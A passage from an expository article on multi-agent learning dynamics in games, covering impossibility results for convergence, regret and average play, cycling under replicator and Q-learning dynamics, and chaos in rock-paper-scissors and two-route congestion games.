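If player 3's payoff for one of its two ways of mismatching rises from 1 to 1.1, player 1's equilibrium probability must move to about 0.524 to keep player 3 indifferent, while the other two stay at 1/2. A rule that converges must leave player 1 at rest there. But player 1's own payoffs haven't changed, so under an uncoupled rule it must also be at rest at that joint policy in the original game. The same holds for every nearby value of player 1's probability, so player 1's rate of change doesn't respond to its own probability, and its diagonal entry in the Jacobian is zero.

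By the same argument, the other two diagonal entries are zero. The diagonal entries of any matrix add up to the sum of its eigenvalues, so the eigenvalues here sum to zero and can't all have negative real parts. The difficulty arises because player 1's equilibrium policy depends on player 3's payoffs, which player 1's rule does not use.

Under the replicator dynamics, the eigenvalues at the equilibrium of Jordan's game are −0.5 and 0.25 ± 0.43i, so the players spiral away from it. On the same time scale, softmax Q-learning subtracts the temperature T from each eigenvalue, which makes the equilibrium stable once T exceeds 0.25. The general guarantee requires T > 2. Q-learning doesn't contradict the theorem, because in the altered games it settles near the Nash equilibrium rather than exactly on it.

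The theorem also allows for rules that use chance and memory. In *Stochastic Uncoupled Dynamics and Nash Equilibrium* (2006), Hart and Mas-Colell showed that uncoupled agents that experiment at random and remember the last two rounds can reach a pure equilibrium, in which no agent randomises, with probability 1 in any game that has one. *Game Connectivity and Adaptive Dynamics* (2023) proves that, when there are many players relative to the number of actions, an even simpler rule reaches a pure equilibrium in all but an exponentially small fraction of the games that have one. Both results rely on random search, which can take a very long time.

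### Rules that may use all the payoffs

If agents could use each other's payoffs, they could compute an equilibrium and head straight for it. Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2023), in *An impossibility theorem in game dynamics*, proved that even this freedom isn't always enough, if convergence has a demanding definition. Their rules are deterministic and continuous, and give the next joint policy from the current one. They must meet two conditions:

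- Every Nash equilibrium is a fixed point.
- There is a continuous Lyapunov function that falls whenever the agents are not at a Nash equilibrium, and has the same value at all equilibria that form one connected set.

Milionis and colleagues found a game with three actions per player for which no learning rule meets both conditions. The game's Nash equilibria form a closed loop. A rule that met both conditions would have to draw the whole space of joint policies towards this loop while keeping every point on it still. This is like pressing a disc onto its rim without moving the rim, which can't be done without tearing the disc.

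The result still allows for a rule that always reaches equilibrium. Biggar and colleagues point out that heading straight for one chosen equilibrium does so from every starting point, even in this game. This rule fails the second condition because agents right beside another equilibrium on the loop may leave it and travel to the chosen one, so the Lyapunov function can't have the same value at both.

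The game is also degenerate, meaning its payoffs contain exact coincidences that almost all games lack. In every non-degenerate game, a learning rule can meet both conditions by heading for one equilibrium. Milionis and colleagues extended the impossibility to approximate equilibria, at which no agent can gain more than a small amount by switching. This version covers a range of games, including non-degenerate ones, but its conditions are stronger because every approximate equilibrium must be a fixed point.

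For most games, then, the obstacle may be computation. Agents must find an equilibrium to head for it, and computer scientists know of no efficient way to do that in general. Biggar and colleagues conjecture that if a rule had practical steps and converged in every game, it would imply an efficient method for finding equilibria, which most experts doubt exists. This is hard to prove because a rule with easy steps might still need an astronomical number of them. They did prove a weaker result, that if such a rule came with an easily computed Lyapunov function, two classes of problems that researchers believe to be different would be equal.

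### Average play

Learners that never settle can still have predictable averages. An agent's regret is the extra payoff it would have earned by playing its single best action in every round, given what the others did. A no-regret rule brings the average regret per round to zero or below, whatever the other agents do.

The replicator dynamics has this property. Dividing its equation by x(a) gives

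d ln x(a)/dt = r(a) − r̄

The right-hand side, added up over time, is the agent's total regret for not always having played a, and the left-hand side adds up to the change in ln x(a). If the agent starts with probability 1/2 on each of two actions, ln x(a) can rise by at most ln 2, about 0.69, because a probability can't exceed 1. Total regret therefore never exceeds ln 2, so average regret goes to zero even if the policy cycles forever.

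If every agent has vanishing regret, the long-run frequencies of their joint actions approach the set of coarse correlated equilibria. These are probability distributions over joint actions from which no agent could gain by committing in advance to one action. *Nash, Conley, and Computation* notes that such guarantees about averages can hold even when play is periodic or chaotic, and that they don't describe how play changes from one round to the next.

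How much this predicts depends on the game. In the one-round Prisoner's Dilemma, each round of cooperation adds at least 1 to an agent's regret, so no-regret learners must almost always defect in the long run. Regret takes the partner's moves as given, so it ignores retaliation. In the Stag Hunt, any mixture of all-stag and all-hare is a coarse correlated equilibrium, so learners could cooperate anywhere from 0 to 100% of the time.

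Czechowski and Piliouras give conditions on the payoffs under which the average total payoff is at least as high as in the worst Nash equilibrium, whether or not the learners settle. Their result applies to groups in which each agent is affected by at most one other.

### Recurrent behaviour as the solution

Another response is to replace the Nash equilibrium as the solution of a game. In *From Nash Equilibria to Chain Recurrent Sets*, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2018) propose using the chain recurrent set, which contains the joint policies that learning can keep returning to. A joint policy is in this set if the learning dynamics can bring the agents back to it with occasional nudges, however small the nudges have to be. Charles Conley proved in the 1970s that every dynamical system of this kind approaches its chain recurrent set, so this solution always exists and learners always converge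 to it.

The chain recurrent set can be too broad to be useful. In Matching Pennies under the replicator dynamics, tiny nudges can carry the players from any loop to any other and back, so the set contains every joint policy in the square. In the Stag Hunt, it consists of the five fixed points, three of which are unstable.

Biggar and colleagues suggest a more specific answer based on attractors, the sets of joint policies that draw in everything nearby. They define the meaning of a game as the rule that turns a distribution of starting policies into a distribution over the attractors of the replicator dynamics. In the Stag Hunt with uniformly random starting policies, this gives about 84% for all-hare and 16% for all-stag, which are the sizes of the two basins. They conjecture that a computer could find a game's attractors efficiently.

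Their answer depends on the choice of learning rule, since softmax Q-learners at T = 0.3 would all end up close to all-hare.

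## Why do learners sometimes go round in circles?

Under the replicator dynamics, the players' strategies in Matching Pennies circle forever on a closed orbit, but small changes to the learning rule can send them to the centre of the square of possible strategy pairs or out towards its edges.

### A quantity that never changes

Let x be the first player's probability of heads and y the second player's. Heads pays the first player y and tails pays 1 − y, so heads is better by 2y − 1. For the second player, heads is better by 1 − 2x. The replicator equation then becomes

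dx/dt = x(1 − x)(2y − 1)

dy/dt = y(1 − y)(1 − 2x)

Now take the quantity H = ln[x(1 − x)] + ln[y(1 − y)]. The derivative of ln[x(1 − x)] with respect to x is (1 − 2x)/[x(1 − x)], and likewise for y, so

dH/dt = (1 − 2x)(2y − 1) + (1 − 2y)(1 − 2x) = 0

H is highest at the centre of the square, and each lower value of H corresponds to one closed loop around the centre. Suppose the players start at x = 0.5 and y = 0.9. The product x(1 − x)y(1 − y) stays at 0.0225, so by the time y has fallen to 0.5, x must have risen to 0.9. The players then pass through (0.5, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.5) and return to their starting point. Small loops take about 12.6 units of time, and larger ones take longer.

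H also measures how far the players are from equilibrium. Apart from a constant, it equals −2 times their Kullback-Leibler divergence from the equilibrium, a standard measure of the difference between two sets of probabilities. H is like the energy of a frictionless pendulum. Lechon-Alonso, Dennehy and colleagues extend this comparison in *Disc Game Dynamics* (2025) by rewriting the replicator equation for symmetric two-player zero-sum games as a system of coupled oscillators.

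### Recurrence in larger zero-sum games

In a zero-sum game, one player's gain is always the other's loss. If such a game has an equilibrium that gives every action a positive probability, learning conserves the sum of x*(a) ln x(a) over all the actions of both players, where x(a) is the current probability of action a and x*(a) is its equilibrium probability. Each player's part of the sum changes at a rate equal to what the player would earn by switching to its equilibrium policy, minus what it earns now. When the two rates are added, the current payoffs cancel because the game is zero-sum. The payoffs from switching also cancel, because each equilibrium policy earns its equilibrium payoff whatever the opponent does.

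Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2017), in *Cycles in adversarial regularized learning*, used this quantity to prove that the players' log-odds stay within bounds. Learning without forgetting also preserves the volume of any patch of policies in log-odds. Henri Poincaré proved in 1890 that, under these two conditions, almost every path returns as close as we like to its starting point, infinitely often, which is called recurrence. If we record a patch of policies at regular intervals as it moves, the copies all have the same volume, and a bounded region can't hold infinitely many of them without overlap. When two copies overlap, running the dynamics backwards shows that a later copy also overlaps the original patch.

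Recurrence rules out convergence, but the path doesn't have to close up. Quasi-periodic motion, for example, is also recurrent.

The result of Mertikopoulos and colleagues also covers networks of players in which each connected pair plays a zero-sum game. It holds for a family of learning rules in which agents maximise their total past payoff minus a penalty that discourages extreme policies. If no equilibrium uses every action, the players first drop the actions that no equilibrium uses and then circle among the rest. For example, suppose the first player in Matching Pennies could also forfeit the round. The probability of forfeiting would shrink to zero, while the players' probabilities of choosing heads or tails would keep cycling. These learners settle only if the game has a single equilibrium and that equilibrium involves no randomising.

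### What small changes do

The multiplicative weights update is a version of the replicator dynamics that moves in finite steps. Each round, it adds the payoff advantage of heads, multiplied by the step size η, to the log-odds of heads. In a plot of the two players' log-odds, the closed orbits of the replicator dynamics are convex curves. Each step follows the tangent to the current curve. Because the curve is convex, this tangent lies outside it, so every step takes the players to a larger loop. At η = 0.1, a small loop grows by about 17% per lap, and at η = 0.01 by about 1.6%.

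Bailey and Piliouras (2018) proved in *Multiplicative Weights Update in Zero-Sum Games* that players move away from the equilibrium and towards the boundary in any zero-sum game with an equilibrium that uses every action. The result also covers steps that shrink over time, but the outward drift depends on the sum of the squared step sizes. If the steps shrink as 1/√t, this sum is infinite and the loops keep growing. If they shrink as 1/t, the sum is finite and the players end up circling on a somewhat larger loop. *Chaos, Extremism and Optimism* (2020) shows that in almost all zero-sum games, players with constant steps don't stay within any reasonable range of the equilibrium, although one of its main theorems doesn't apply to standard rock-paper-scissors.

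This drift can also mislead researchers. Lechon-Alonso and colleagues point out that the replicator dynamics keeps a constant distance from the equilibrium in continuous time but diverges from it in a discrete-time simulation.

**Exploration.** Forgetting pulls the players inwards instead. Kianercy and Galstyan showed that in continuous time, softmax Q-learners in Matching Pennies reach the centre from every starting point, at any positive temperature T. Near the centre, each lap multiplies the size of the loop by e^(−4πT), which shrinks it by about 92% at T = 0.2 and about 22% at T = 0.02.

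When these learners move in steps, forgetting has to outweigh the outward drift. Each update multiplies a small deviation from the centre by 1 − α ± (α/2T)i. The deviation shrinks if the absolute value of this factor is below 1, which means

(1 − α)² + α²/(4T²) < 1, or α < 2/(1 + 1/(4T²))

At T = 0.2 the learning rate must be below about 0.28, and at T = 0.1 below about 0.08. At low temperatures the limit is close to 8T², so halving the temperature cuts the limit to about a quarter. Above T = 0.5, any learning rate up to 1 works.

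Exploration also makes larger groups of agents settle if their interests are opposed. In *Exploration-Exploitation in Multi-Agent Competition*, Leonardos, Piliouras and Spendlove (2021) proved that continuous Q-learning in zero-sum networks converges to the unique quantal response equilibrium at any positive temperature, with any number of agents. Even a little exploration is enough, unlike in arbitrary games, because the agents' effects on their total distance from equilibrium cancel out.

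**Optimistic updates.** An optimistic learner assumes that the latest change in payoffs will repeat. If the advantage of heads was 0.1 in the previous round and is 0.2 now, the learner updates as if it were 0.3. On a loop, the direction of motion keeps turning inwards, so a learner that anticipates the next direction moves towards the inside of the loop. Near the centre of Matching Pennies, an ordinary step enlarges the loop by a fraction of about η²/8, while an optimistic step shrinks it by about the same fraction.

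The table compares the rules for small loops in Matching Pennies. The last three rows use a step size of 0.1, which for the Q-learners means α = 0.02 at T = 0.2.

| Learning rule | Change in the size of the loop per lap |
|---|---|
| Replicator equation | None |
| Finite steps without forgetting | 17% larger |
| Optimistic steps without forgetting | 15% smaller |
| Finite steps with forgetting | 90% smaller |

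Optimistic learning can be very slow in other games. Lazarsfeld, Barakat and colleagues (2026), in *When and Why is Optimistic Multiplicative Weights Slow?*, ran it for 1,500 steps in two games with two actions per player. It converged much more slowly when the equilibrium probabilities were 0.9 and 0.1 than when they were both 0.5. Near the edge of the square, each step only slightly reduces the energy-like quantity that measures distance from equilibrium. They proved that the number of steps needed can grow exponentially with 1/δ, where δ is the smallest probability in the equilibrium.

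Earlier proofs of convergence for zero-sum games assumed the equilibrium was unique. In *Last-Iterate Convergence of Optimistic Multiplicative Weight Update*, Orabona (2026) proved convergence without this assumption for any sufficiently small constant step size, using a key argument found with the help of ChatGPT. The proof gives no limit on how long convergence takes.

### Limit cycles

A slight change to the learning rule can turn all the closed orbits into spirals, but a limit cycle usually survives such a change with a slightly different shape.

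Q-learners in Matching Pennies can settle into a loop if their steps are too large. At temperature T = 0.1 and learning rate α = 0.1, they spiral away from the centre, but forgetting keeps them from reaching the edges. They approach a loop on which each player's probability of heads swings between about 0.17 and 0.83, and each lap takes about 14 updates. Players who start outside this loop spiral inwards to it.

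The Poincaré-Bendixson theorem allows limit cycles in two dimensions, but it doesn't show whether a particular learning rule has any. In continuous time, two agents with two actions each can't have a limit cycle inside the square of possible strategy pairs, with or without forgetting, because of how these rules change area in log-odds coordinates.

With a third agent, limit cycles become possible, for example in Jordan's game, where each player tries to mismatch the next. Czechowski and Piliouras use a theorem by John Mallet-Paret and Hal Smith, which extends the Poincaré-Bendixson result to rings in which each variable's rate of change depends only on its own value and that of its neighbour on one side. The log-odds of Q-learners in Jordan's game form such a ring. Below T = 0.25 their only fixed point is unstable, and forgetting keeps the log-odds bounded. The learners must therefore settle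 into a cycle unless all three start with the same probability.

When the same players learn without forgetting, they spiral out towards a ring of six corners, at each of which two of the three players earn 1. Close to the ring, each stay at a corner lasts about 1.6 times as long as the one before, so the players keep going round but never at regular intervals.

Shapley found similar behaviour in 1964 with fictitious play, a learning rule in which each player chooses the best reply to the opponent's past choices, all weighted equally. In his game, both players pick a number from 1 to 3. The first player scores a point if the numbers match. The second scores a point by picking the number one below the first player's, or 3 if the first player picks 1. Otherwise, a player scores nothing.

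Suppose both begin with 1. The first player has no reason to change, but the second eventually switches to 3. The first then switches to 3, the second switches to 2, and so on through six combinations before the sequence repeats. As the record of past choices grows, it takes more rounds for a player to switch. Each run of identical choices is eventually about 1.47 times as long as the last, so a full cycle takes about ten times as long as the previous one. The frequencies of past choices therefore never converge, but approach a hexagonal loop around the equilibrium. Ulrich Berger describes this loop as asymptotically stable, which makes it a limit cycle even though each lap takes longer.

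Fictitious play converges in two-player games that are zero-sum or where each player has two actions. Shapley thought a counterexample needed at least three actions and a mixture of coordination and competition.

People don't behave quite as learning theory predicts. In *A Simple Test of Learning Theory*, fixed pairs of people repeatedly played one of two games with three actions each. Theory predicted that learning would be unstable in one of the games if the payoffs were high enough. People's choices showed strong cycles, but average play was close to equilibrium in every version of the experiment.

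### Does cycling harm anyone?

In Matching Pennies, players who cycle earn 1/2 each on average, the same as at equilibrium. After a full lap, the first player's log-odds are back where they started, so its gains from leaning towards heads and towards tails have cancelled and y has averaged 1/2. The same argument gives an average of 1/2 for x. But stopping at the wrong moment can leave a player easy to exploit. If a developer freezes the first player's policy at x = 0.9, an opponent who always chooses tails will win 90% of the time.

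In Shapley's game, both players do better by cycling. In each round of the cycle, one player or the other earns 1, whereas their combined payoff at equilibrium is 2/3. In the long run, each player's average payoff swings between about 0.41 and 0.59, compared with 1/3 at equilibrium. In Jordan's game, the players' combined payoff is 2 near the ring of corners and 1.5 at equilibrium.

Cycling can also go together with almost complete cooperation. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to cooperate in a changing world*, studied a population of actor-critic learners that choose among 100 strategies for a repeated game. Cooperating costs an agent 1 and gives its partner 5. Each strategy consists of two probabilities of cooperating, one for after the partner has cooperated and one for after it has defected. The population first moved to Always Defect and then to Tit-for-Tat, which copies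 the partner's last move. It ended in a cycle among three strategies:

| Strategy | Cooperates after cooperation | Cooperates after defection |
|---|---|---|
| Generous Tit-for-Tat | 99% | 24% |
| Always Cooperate | 99% | 99% |
| Anti-Tit-for-Tat | 1% | 99% |

Differences in long-run payoffs drive the cycle. Agents using Generous Tit-for-Tat earn only 3.84 per round with one another, because occasional slips lead to some retaliation. An agent using Always Cooperate does better, earning 3.92. Once Always Cooperate is common, Anti-Tit-for-Tat can exploit it and earn 4.93. But Always Cooperate loses 0.89 per round against Anti-Tit-for-Tat, while Generous Tit-for-Tat still earns 1.61. If only these three strategies are in use, Generous Tit-for-Tat earns more than Always Cooperate again once about 3% of agents use Anti-Tit-for-Tat. This helps explain why cooperation stayed close to 100% throughout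 the cycle, and the average payoff close to that of mutual cooperation.

Cycling is much worse for the single agent in Barfuss and Mann's task, which can't tell which of two places it is in. At a low temperature, it switches between "always left" and "always right" and earns about −1 per step. The best it can do without memory is choose at random, which earns 0 on average. At a higher temperature, it learned to do this in about 580 updates.

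As in Matching Pennies, the low-temperature agent cycles because its steps are too large for the temperature. When it is close to choosing at random, each update multiplies its log-odds of choosing left by about −3, so every correction overshoots by more than the last. The learning rate was 0.01, and the same equations imply that the agent would have settled on random choice at any rate below about 0.005. Barfuss and Mann found that letting the agent remember its last action was a better remedy. Within two updates, it learned to alternate between left and right, earning the maximum of 1 per step.

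## When does learning become chaotic, and how is that shown?

Chaos, unlike cycling, makes learners impossible to predict far ahead, and it can arise in games as simple as rock-paper-scissors.

### Rock-paper-scissors

In rock-paper-scissors, each player's policy has two free numbers, since the third probability follows from the other two, so the joint policy has four. That is enough for chaos in continuous time. Sato, Akiyama and Farmer found chaos in this game (*Chaos in learning a simple two-person game*, 2002), and Sato and Crutchfield recount and extend their result.

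The payoff is 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. In a tie, one player gets ε and the other gets −ε, so the game is zero-sum for any ε. It also keeps its usual equilibrium, in which both players choose each move with probability 1/3.

If ties have zero payoff, the replicator dynamics conserves two quantities, one of which is the energy-like distance from equilibrium. Each conserved quantity removes one dimension, so every path stays on a two-dimensional torus, a surface shaped like the skin of a doughnut. Motion on it is at most quasi-periodic. If ties have a nonzero payoff, only the energy-like quantity is sure to be conserved. A path can then move through three dimensions, which makes chaos possible.

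Sato and Crutchfield simulated the game with ε = 0.5 from 23 random starting points, all with the same energy. Some paths stayed on tori and others were chaotic. In two of their examples, one player starts with probabilities of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7 for the three moves. The motion is quasi-periodic if the other player starts with 0.30, 0.05 and 0.65, but chaotic if that player starts with 0.05, 0.35 and 0.60.

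### The Lyapunov exponent

The usual test for chaos is the largest Lyapunov exponent, λ. If two paths start a tiny distance d apart, they are roughly d·e^(λt) apart after time t. Simulating both paths gives only a rough estimate, because the gap stops growing once it is as wide as the region the learners move in. Researchers therefore usually follow one path and use the Jacobian matrix at each point to calculate how an infinitesimal deviation would grow.

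With a single variable, the Jacobian is the slope of the update rule, and λ is the average of ln|slope| along the path. In the doubling example, the slope is always 2, so λ = ln 2, or about 0.69 per step.

A system with several variables has as many exponents as dimensions. Multiplying the Jacobians together isn't enough to find them all, because nearly every deviation soon turns towards the direction of fastest growth. Barfuss and colleagues therefore use QR decomposition, a standard method that resets the deviations to perpendicular directions after each step and records how much each one stretched.

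The Lyapunov exponents add up to the average rate at which a small patch of policies grows or shrinks in volume. In zero-sum rock-paper-scissors without forgetting, they come in pairs of λ and −λ, so a patch stretches in one direction and thins in another while its volume stays the same.

Forgetting makes the sum of the exponents negative, but chaos is still possible. Sato and Crutchfield gave both players a forgetting rate of 0.01, which made the four exponents add up to −0.04. With tie payoffs of 0.5 and 0.025, the players approached a limit cycle. With 0.5 and −0.365, they approached a chaotic attractor, which draws in nearby paths but separates them once they are on it. When Sato and Crutchfield varied the second payoff from −1 to 1, the largest exponent was positive over a substantial part of the range. If the payoffs are 0.5 and −0.5, the game is zero-sum, and the theorem by Leonardos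 and colleagues guarantees that forgetful players settle.

### A choice between two routes

Learning in discrete steps can be chaotic even with a single variable. In *The route to chaos in routing games*, Chotibut, Falniowski and colleagues (2019) studied a large population of drivers who choose between two routes every day. Let N be the amount of traffic and x the share of drivers on the first route. Each driver's travel time is (1 − b)Nx on the first route and bN(1 − x) on the second. The game's equilibrium is x = b, where the two travel times are equal and the total travel time is lowest.

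All the drivers use the multiplicative weights update with learning rate ε. It multiplies the probability of each route by (1 − ε) raised to the power of that route's latest cost, then rescales. The next day's share is

x′ = x / [x + (1 − x) exp(a(x − b))], where a = N ln[1/(1 − ε)]

For the log-odds L, the rule is simpler:

L′ = L − a(x − b)

If too many drivers took the first route today, the log-odds of taking it tomorrow fall by *a* times the excess. More traffic raises *a* because the same excess then creates a larger difference in cost. Faster learning raises *a* because drivers react more strongly to a given difference.

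Near the equilibrium, increasing L by a small amount increases x by b(1 − b) times as much. Each day therefore multiplies a small deviation in L by 1 − ab(1 − b). The deviation shrinks only if this factor is above −1, which requires ab(1 − b) < 2. For b = 0.3, the equilibrium becomes unstable when a exceeds about 9.5, or when N exceeds about 950 at a learning rate of 1%. Beyond this point, drivers overcorrect by more each day.

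The table shows what happens for b = 0.3 as a increases.

| a | Share of drivers on the first route, day by day | Average total cost, relative to the optimum | Lyapunov exponent per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 30% | 1.00 | −0.12 |
| 11 | 50%, 10%, then repeats | 1.19 | −1.8 |
| 13 | 59%, 3%, 52%, 6%, then repeats | 1.31 | −0.05 |
| 15.1 | Chaotic, between about 0.5% and 71% | About 1.3 | About 0.3 |
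| 18 | 82%, 0.04%, 8%, then repeats | 1.65 | −0.24 |

Away from the equilibrium, the daily growth factor is 1 − ax(1 − x), and the exponent is the average logarithm of its absolute value. At a = 15.1, for example, shares of 40%, 13%, 66% and 0.8% on successive days give factors of −2.6, −0.7, −2.4 and 0.9. Over these four days, a small difference between two starting points grows to about 3.8 times its original size, an average exponential growth rate of 0.33 per day.

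The bifurcation at a = 9.5 is a period doubling, in which a cycle twice as long replaces the previous behaviour. The cycle's length doubles again at about a = 12.9, and further doublings follow at ever shorter intervals in a until the behaviour becomes chaotic. Windows of periodic behaviour interrupt the chaos, and a = 18 lies in one of them.

Chotibut and colleagues proved that only one doubling occurs, at a = 8, when the two routes are identical (b = 0.5). Above a = 8, almost every starting point leads to a two-day cycle. At a = 20, more than 99% of drivers take the same route and switch together the next day, which almost doubles the total cost.

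This is a potential game, in which the drivers would reach the equilibrium if they took small enough steps. They don't settle because each step is too large and takes them past the minimum of the cost function they are descending.

### Average play and its cost

Although the drivers don't settle, their average behaviour is simple. Adding up the log-odds rule over T days gives

L(T) − L(0) = −a Σ(x − b)

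The log-odds stay within fixed bounds, so dividing by T shows that the average of x − b goes to zero. In every row of the table, the share of drivers on the first route averages exactly 30%.

Each route's average cost is therefore the same as at equilibrium, but the average cost to drivers is higher because more of them take a route on the days when its cost is high. At a = 11, their average daily cost is 0.25N, compared with 0.21N for a driver who always takes the same route. Chotibut and colleagues proved that average regret approaches N times the variance of x if this variance converges. With a fixed learning rate, regret doesn't vanish, whereas under the replicator dynamics it does.

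Both players in zero-sum rock-paper-scissors still average their equilibrium payoffs when learning is chaotic. *Heterogeneity, reinforcement learning, and chaos in population games* (2025) describes chaos in congestion games as more worrying, because it means that agents whose interests are closely aligned keep failing to coordinate.

### Chaos proved from a cycle of three

A positive exponent in a simulation is strong evidence of chaos, but not proof. Chotibut and colleagues proved that the drivers' behaviour is chaotic in a different sense, which Tien-Yien Li and James Yorke introduced in 1975. A system has Li-Yorke chaos if it has an uncountable set of starting points in which every pair is scrambled, meaning that their paths keep coming arbitrarily close together and keep moving apart by at least some fixed distance. Li and Yorke proved that a continuous rule for a single variable confined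 to an interval has this property whenever it has an orbit of period three, which repeats every three steps.

The three-day cycle at a = 18 shows why. The share goes from 0.04% to 8%, then to 82%, then back to 0.04%. Let A be the range from 0.04% to 8%, and B the range from 8% to 82%. The ends of A move to 8% and 82%, so by continuity the shares in A spread across all of B in one day. The ends of B move to 82% and 0.04%, so the shares in B spread across both A and B. So for any sequence of As and Bs without two As in a row, some starting share follows that sequence, and most such sequences never repeat.

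Chotibut and colleagues proved that, for every b other than 0.5, an orbit of period three exists once a is large enough. For b = 0.3, it appears when a reaches about 17.9.

Li-Yorke chaos can exist without being observed in practice. At a = 18, the three-day cycle is stable and almost every starting share leads to it, so a typical path has a negative Lyapunov exponent. Irregular paths also exist, but a random starting share has zero probability of producing one. At a = 15.1, typical paths are chaotic even though there is no three-day cycle yet.

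### Slower or more cautious learning

For a fixed amount of traffic, a low enough learning rate keeps a below the threshold, but a rate that is safe for one population can be too high for a larger one. A learning rate that shrinks over time also brings a below the threshold eventually, but if the rate falls as 1/√t and N is 100,000, a takes about 110 million days to drop below 9.5. Chotibut and colleagues point out that chaos can continue forever if traffic grows fast enough to offset the falling rate.

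*Chaos Persists in Large-Scale Multi-Agent Learning Despite Adaptive Learning Rates* (Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, Metaxas and colleagues, 2023) studies drivers who adjust their learning rate to their experience. They learn slowly when one route has clearly been better on average, and quickly when the two have been about equal. Average play approaches the equilibrium, so the routes end up looking equal and the learning rate rises towards its maximum. The paper proves that Li-Yorke chaos persists in large populations. The proof matches infinite sequences of zeros and ones to starting points, so that scrambled sequences give scrambled paths. It can't use the theorem about period three, because the rule changes from day to day.

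A similar threshold exists in forecasting. *Multi-agent Performative Prediction* (Piliouras and Yu, 2022) models several agents predicting an outcome that their own predictions affect, as when hedge funds trade on price forecasts. The agents converge if they learn slowly enough. But in some settings, for any fixed learning rate, the dynamics become Li-Yorke chaotic once the agents' combined influence on the outcome is large enough.

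Learning can be chaotic even when an equilibrium is stable. *Risk-Sensitive Learning in Population Games under Extreme Events* (Metaxas and Sapsis, 2026) adds a second variable, the drivers' belief about the risk of a rare disruption on one route, to the two-route model. For some parameters, a stable equilibrium coexists with a chaotic attractor, so the drivers' starting point determines whether they settle at the equilibrium or behave chaotically. Average play still converges to the equilibrium.

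### Matching Pennies with two states

A changing environment can also add the dimensions required for chaos. In a two-state version of Matching Pennies, the first agent wins in state 1 if the coins match and in state 2 if they differ. Only the first agent's choices affect the state. Each agent has a separate probability of playing heads in each state, so the joint policy is defined by four numbers.

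Geng and colleagues studied actor-critic learners in this game in continuous time. Without entropy regularisation, the outcome depends on the discount factor γ:

- At γ = 0, the agents ignore the next state, so they play two unrelated games. Their policies follow a closed loop in each state.
- At γ = 0.5, each agent's learning in one state depends on its prospects in the other, and the path winds around a torus.
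- At γ = 0.95, the motion is chaotic.

When Geng and colleagues shifted the starting policies by 0.001, the new path was indistinguishable from the old one at γ = 0 and γ = 0.5. At γ = 0.95, the two gradually separated. The largest Lyapunov exponent was zero up to a threshold γ and positive above it. Simulated learners with finite batches followed the equations closely at γ = 0.5 but drifted from them at γ = 0.95, because chaos amplified their random errors.

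Barfuss and colleagues had earlier studied Q-learning, SARSA and actor-critic learning in a similar game, but their learners moved in jumps.

| | Barfuss and colleagues | Geng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Discrete updates | Continuous |
| If the first agent plays heads | The next state is state 2 | The state changes |
| If the first agent plays tails | The next state is state 1 | The state stays the same |
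| Largest exponent for actor-critic learners without entropy regularisation, as γ varies | Always above zero | Zero below a threshold, positive above it |

With a temperature of 0.2 and a high learning rate of α = 0.8, the Q-learners and SARSA learners in Barfuss's game cycled among four joint policies when the discount factor γ was low. At higher γ, they moved around the centre through many different points, with a Lyapunov exponent close to zero. Once γ was slightly above 0.5, they settled at the centre, where they chose each action with probability 1/2.

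The stability condition for ordinary Matching Pennies predicts this threshold for SARSA learners. Near the centre, the two states have almost the same value, so only immediate rewards matter, and the update rule multiplies them by 1 − γ. The condition becomes

(1 − α)² + α²(1 − γ)²/(4T²) < 1

which gives γ > 0.51 for these parameters. Farsighted learners settle more easily here because the smaller weight on immediate rewards makes their jumps smaller.

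The actor-critic results need more caution, because the positive exponents at a learning rate of α = 0.8 are weak evidence of chaos. At this rate, the learners appeared to get stuck at one of the 16 corners of the policy space, with no regularity in which corner they reached. If an agent at a corner would gain by switching, the Jacobian gives a positive exponent there, even though numerical rounding has stopped the policy from moving. The weight of 1 − γ on rewards would also help explain why the exponent tended to fall as γ rose.

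Being stuck at a corner doesn't explain everything, however. At a low learning rate of α = 0.02, actor-critic learners still seemed to move chaotically at γ = 0.1, where Geng's continuous learners would be orderly. Jumps probably cause this, since they push learners that don't forget away from the centre of Matching Pennies. But the two studies also used different rules for changing the state, and neither tested the differences one at a time.

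### Entropy regularisation as damping

Entropy regularisation pulls each log-odds towards zero at a rate of αη/T, where η is the weight of the reward for randomness. With N agents, K states and M actions, the joint policy has NK(M − 1) independent log-odds. Geng and colleagues proved that entropy regularisation therefore shrinks the volume of a patch of policies at a rate of NK(M − 1)αη/T, in addition to any effect from the rewards. Two-state Matching Pennies has four log-odds, so the rate is 4αη/T.

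The rock-paper-scissors example shows that a shrinking volume alone doesn't prevent chaos. In this game, the centre also becomes a stable fixed point. Without the entropy reward, the dynamics near the centre match those of two separate games of Matching Pennies, and the eigenvalues are purely imaginary. The entropy reward subtracts αη/T from each eigenvalue, so in continuous time any positive η makes the centre stable.

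This calculation covers only policies near the centre. Geng and colleagues report that the centre attracts the learners from any starting policy, and they illustrate this with ten simulated runs for each setting, started from random policies. In those runs, the chaos and the endless cycling disappeared, and the two agents ended with equal payoffs.

### Predicting frequencies instead of paths

When the drivers' behaviour is chaotic, we can't forecast their route choices far ahead, but we can often forecast how frequently each split of traffic will occur. *Natural Invariant Measures for Chaotic Game Dynamics* (Bielawski, Chotibut and colleagues, 2026) does this for the two-route game. Suppose we recorded the share x of drivers on the first route every day for many years and drew a histogram. A natural invariant measure is the distribution that such histograms approach from typical starting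 points in some region. It gives the long-run average of any continuous function of x, including total cost and regret.

Average play determines the long-run average of any quantity that is linear in x, such as the cost of each route. The averages of total cost and regret also depend on how widely x varies, so finding them requires the whole distribution of x. Both are convex in x, so their averages can't be lower than their equilibrium values.

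A game can have more than one such distribution. At a = 26 and b = 0.3868, Bielawski and colleagues found both a stable four-day cycle and a stable six-day cycle. At nearby parameters, chaos replaces the four-day cycle while the six-day cycle remains. The average share of drivers on the first route is b in every case, but the average total cost can depend on where the drivers start.

The behaviour can also be very sensitive to the parameters. If b is a fraction k/n in lowest terms and a is large enough, almost every starting point leads to a cycle of n days. Drivers with b = 0.30 would then end up in a 10-day cycle, and drivers with b = 0.31 in a 100-day cycle.

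Mikhail Lyubich proved that for a simpler family of one-variable rules, almost every parameter value gives either a stable cycle or a smooth distribution of this kind. Bielawski and colleagues suspect the same is true of the two-route game, but they haven't proved it. Games with more variables are even harder to analyze, because the distributions can be fractal.

### Games that can imitate any system

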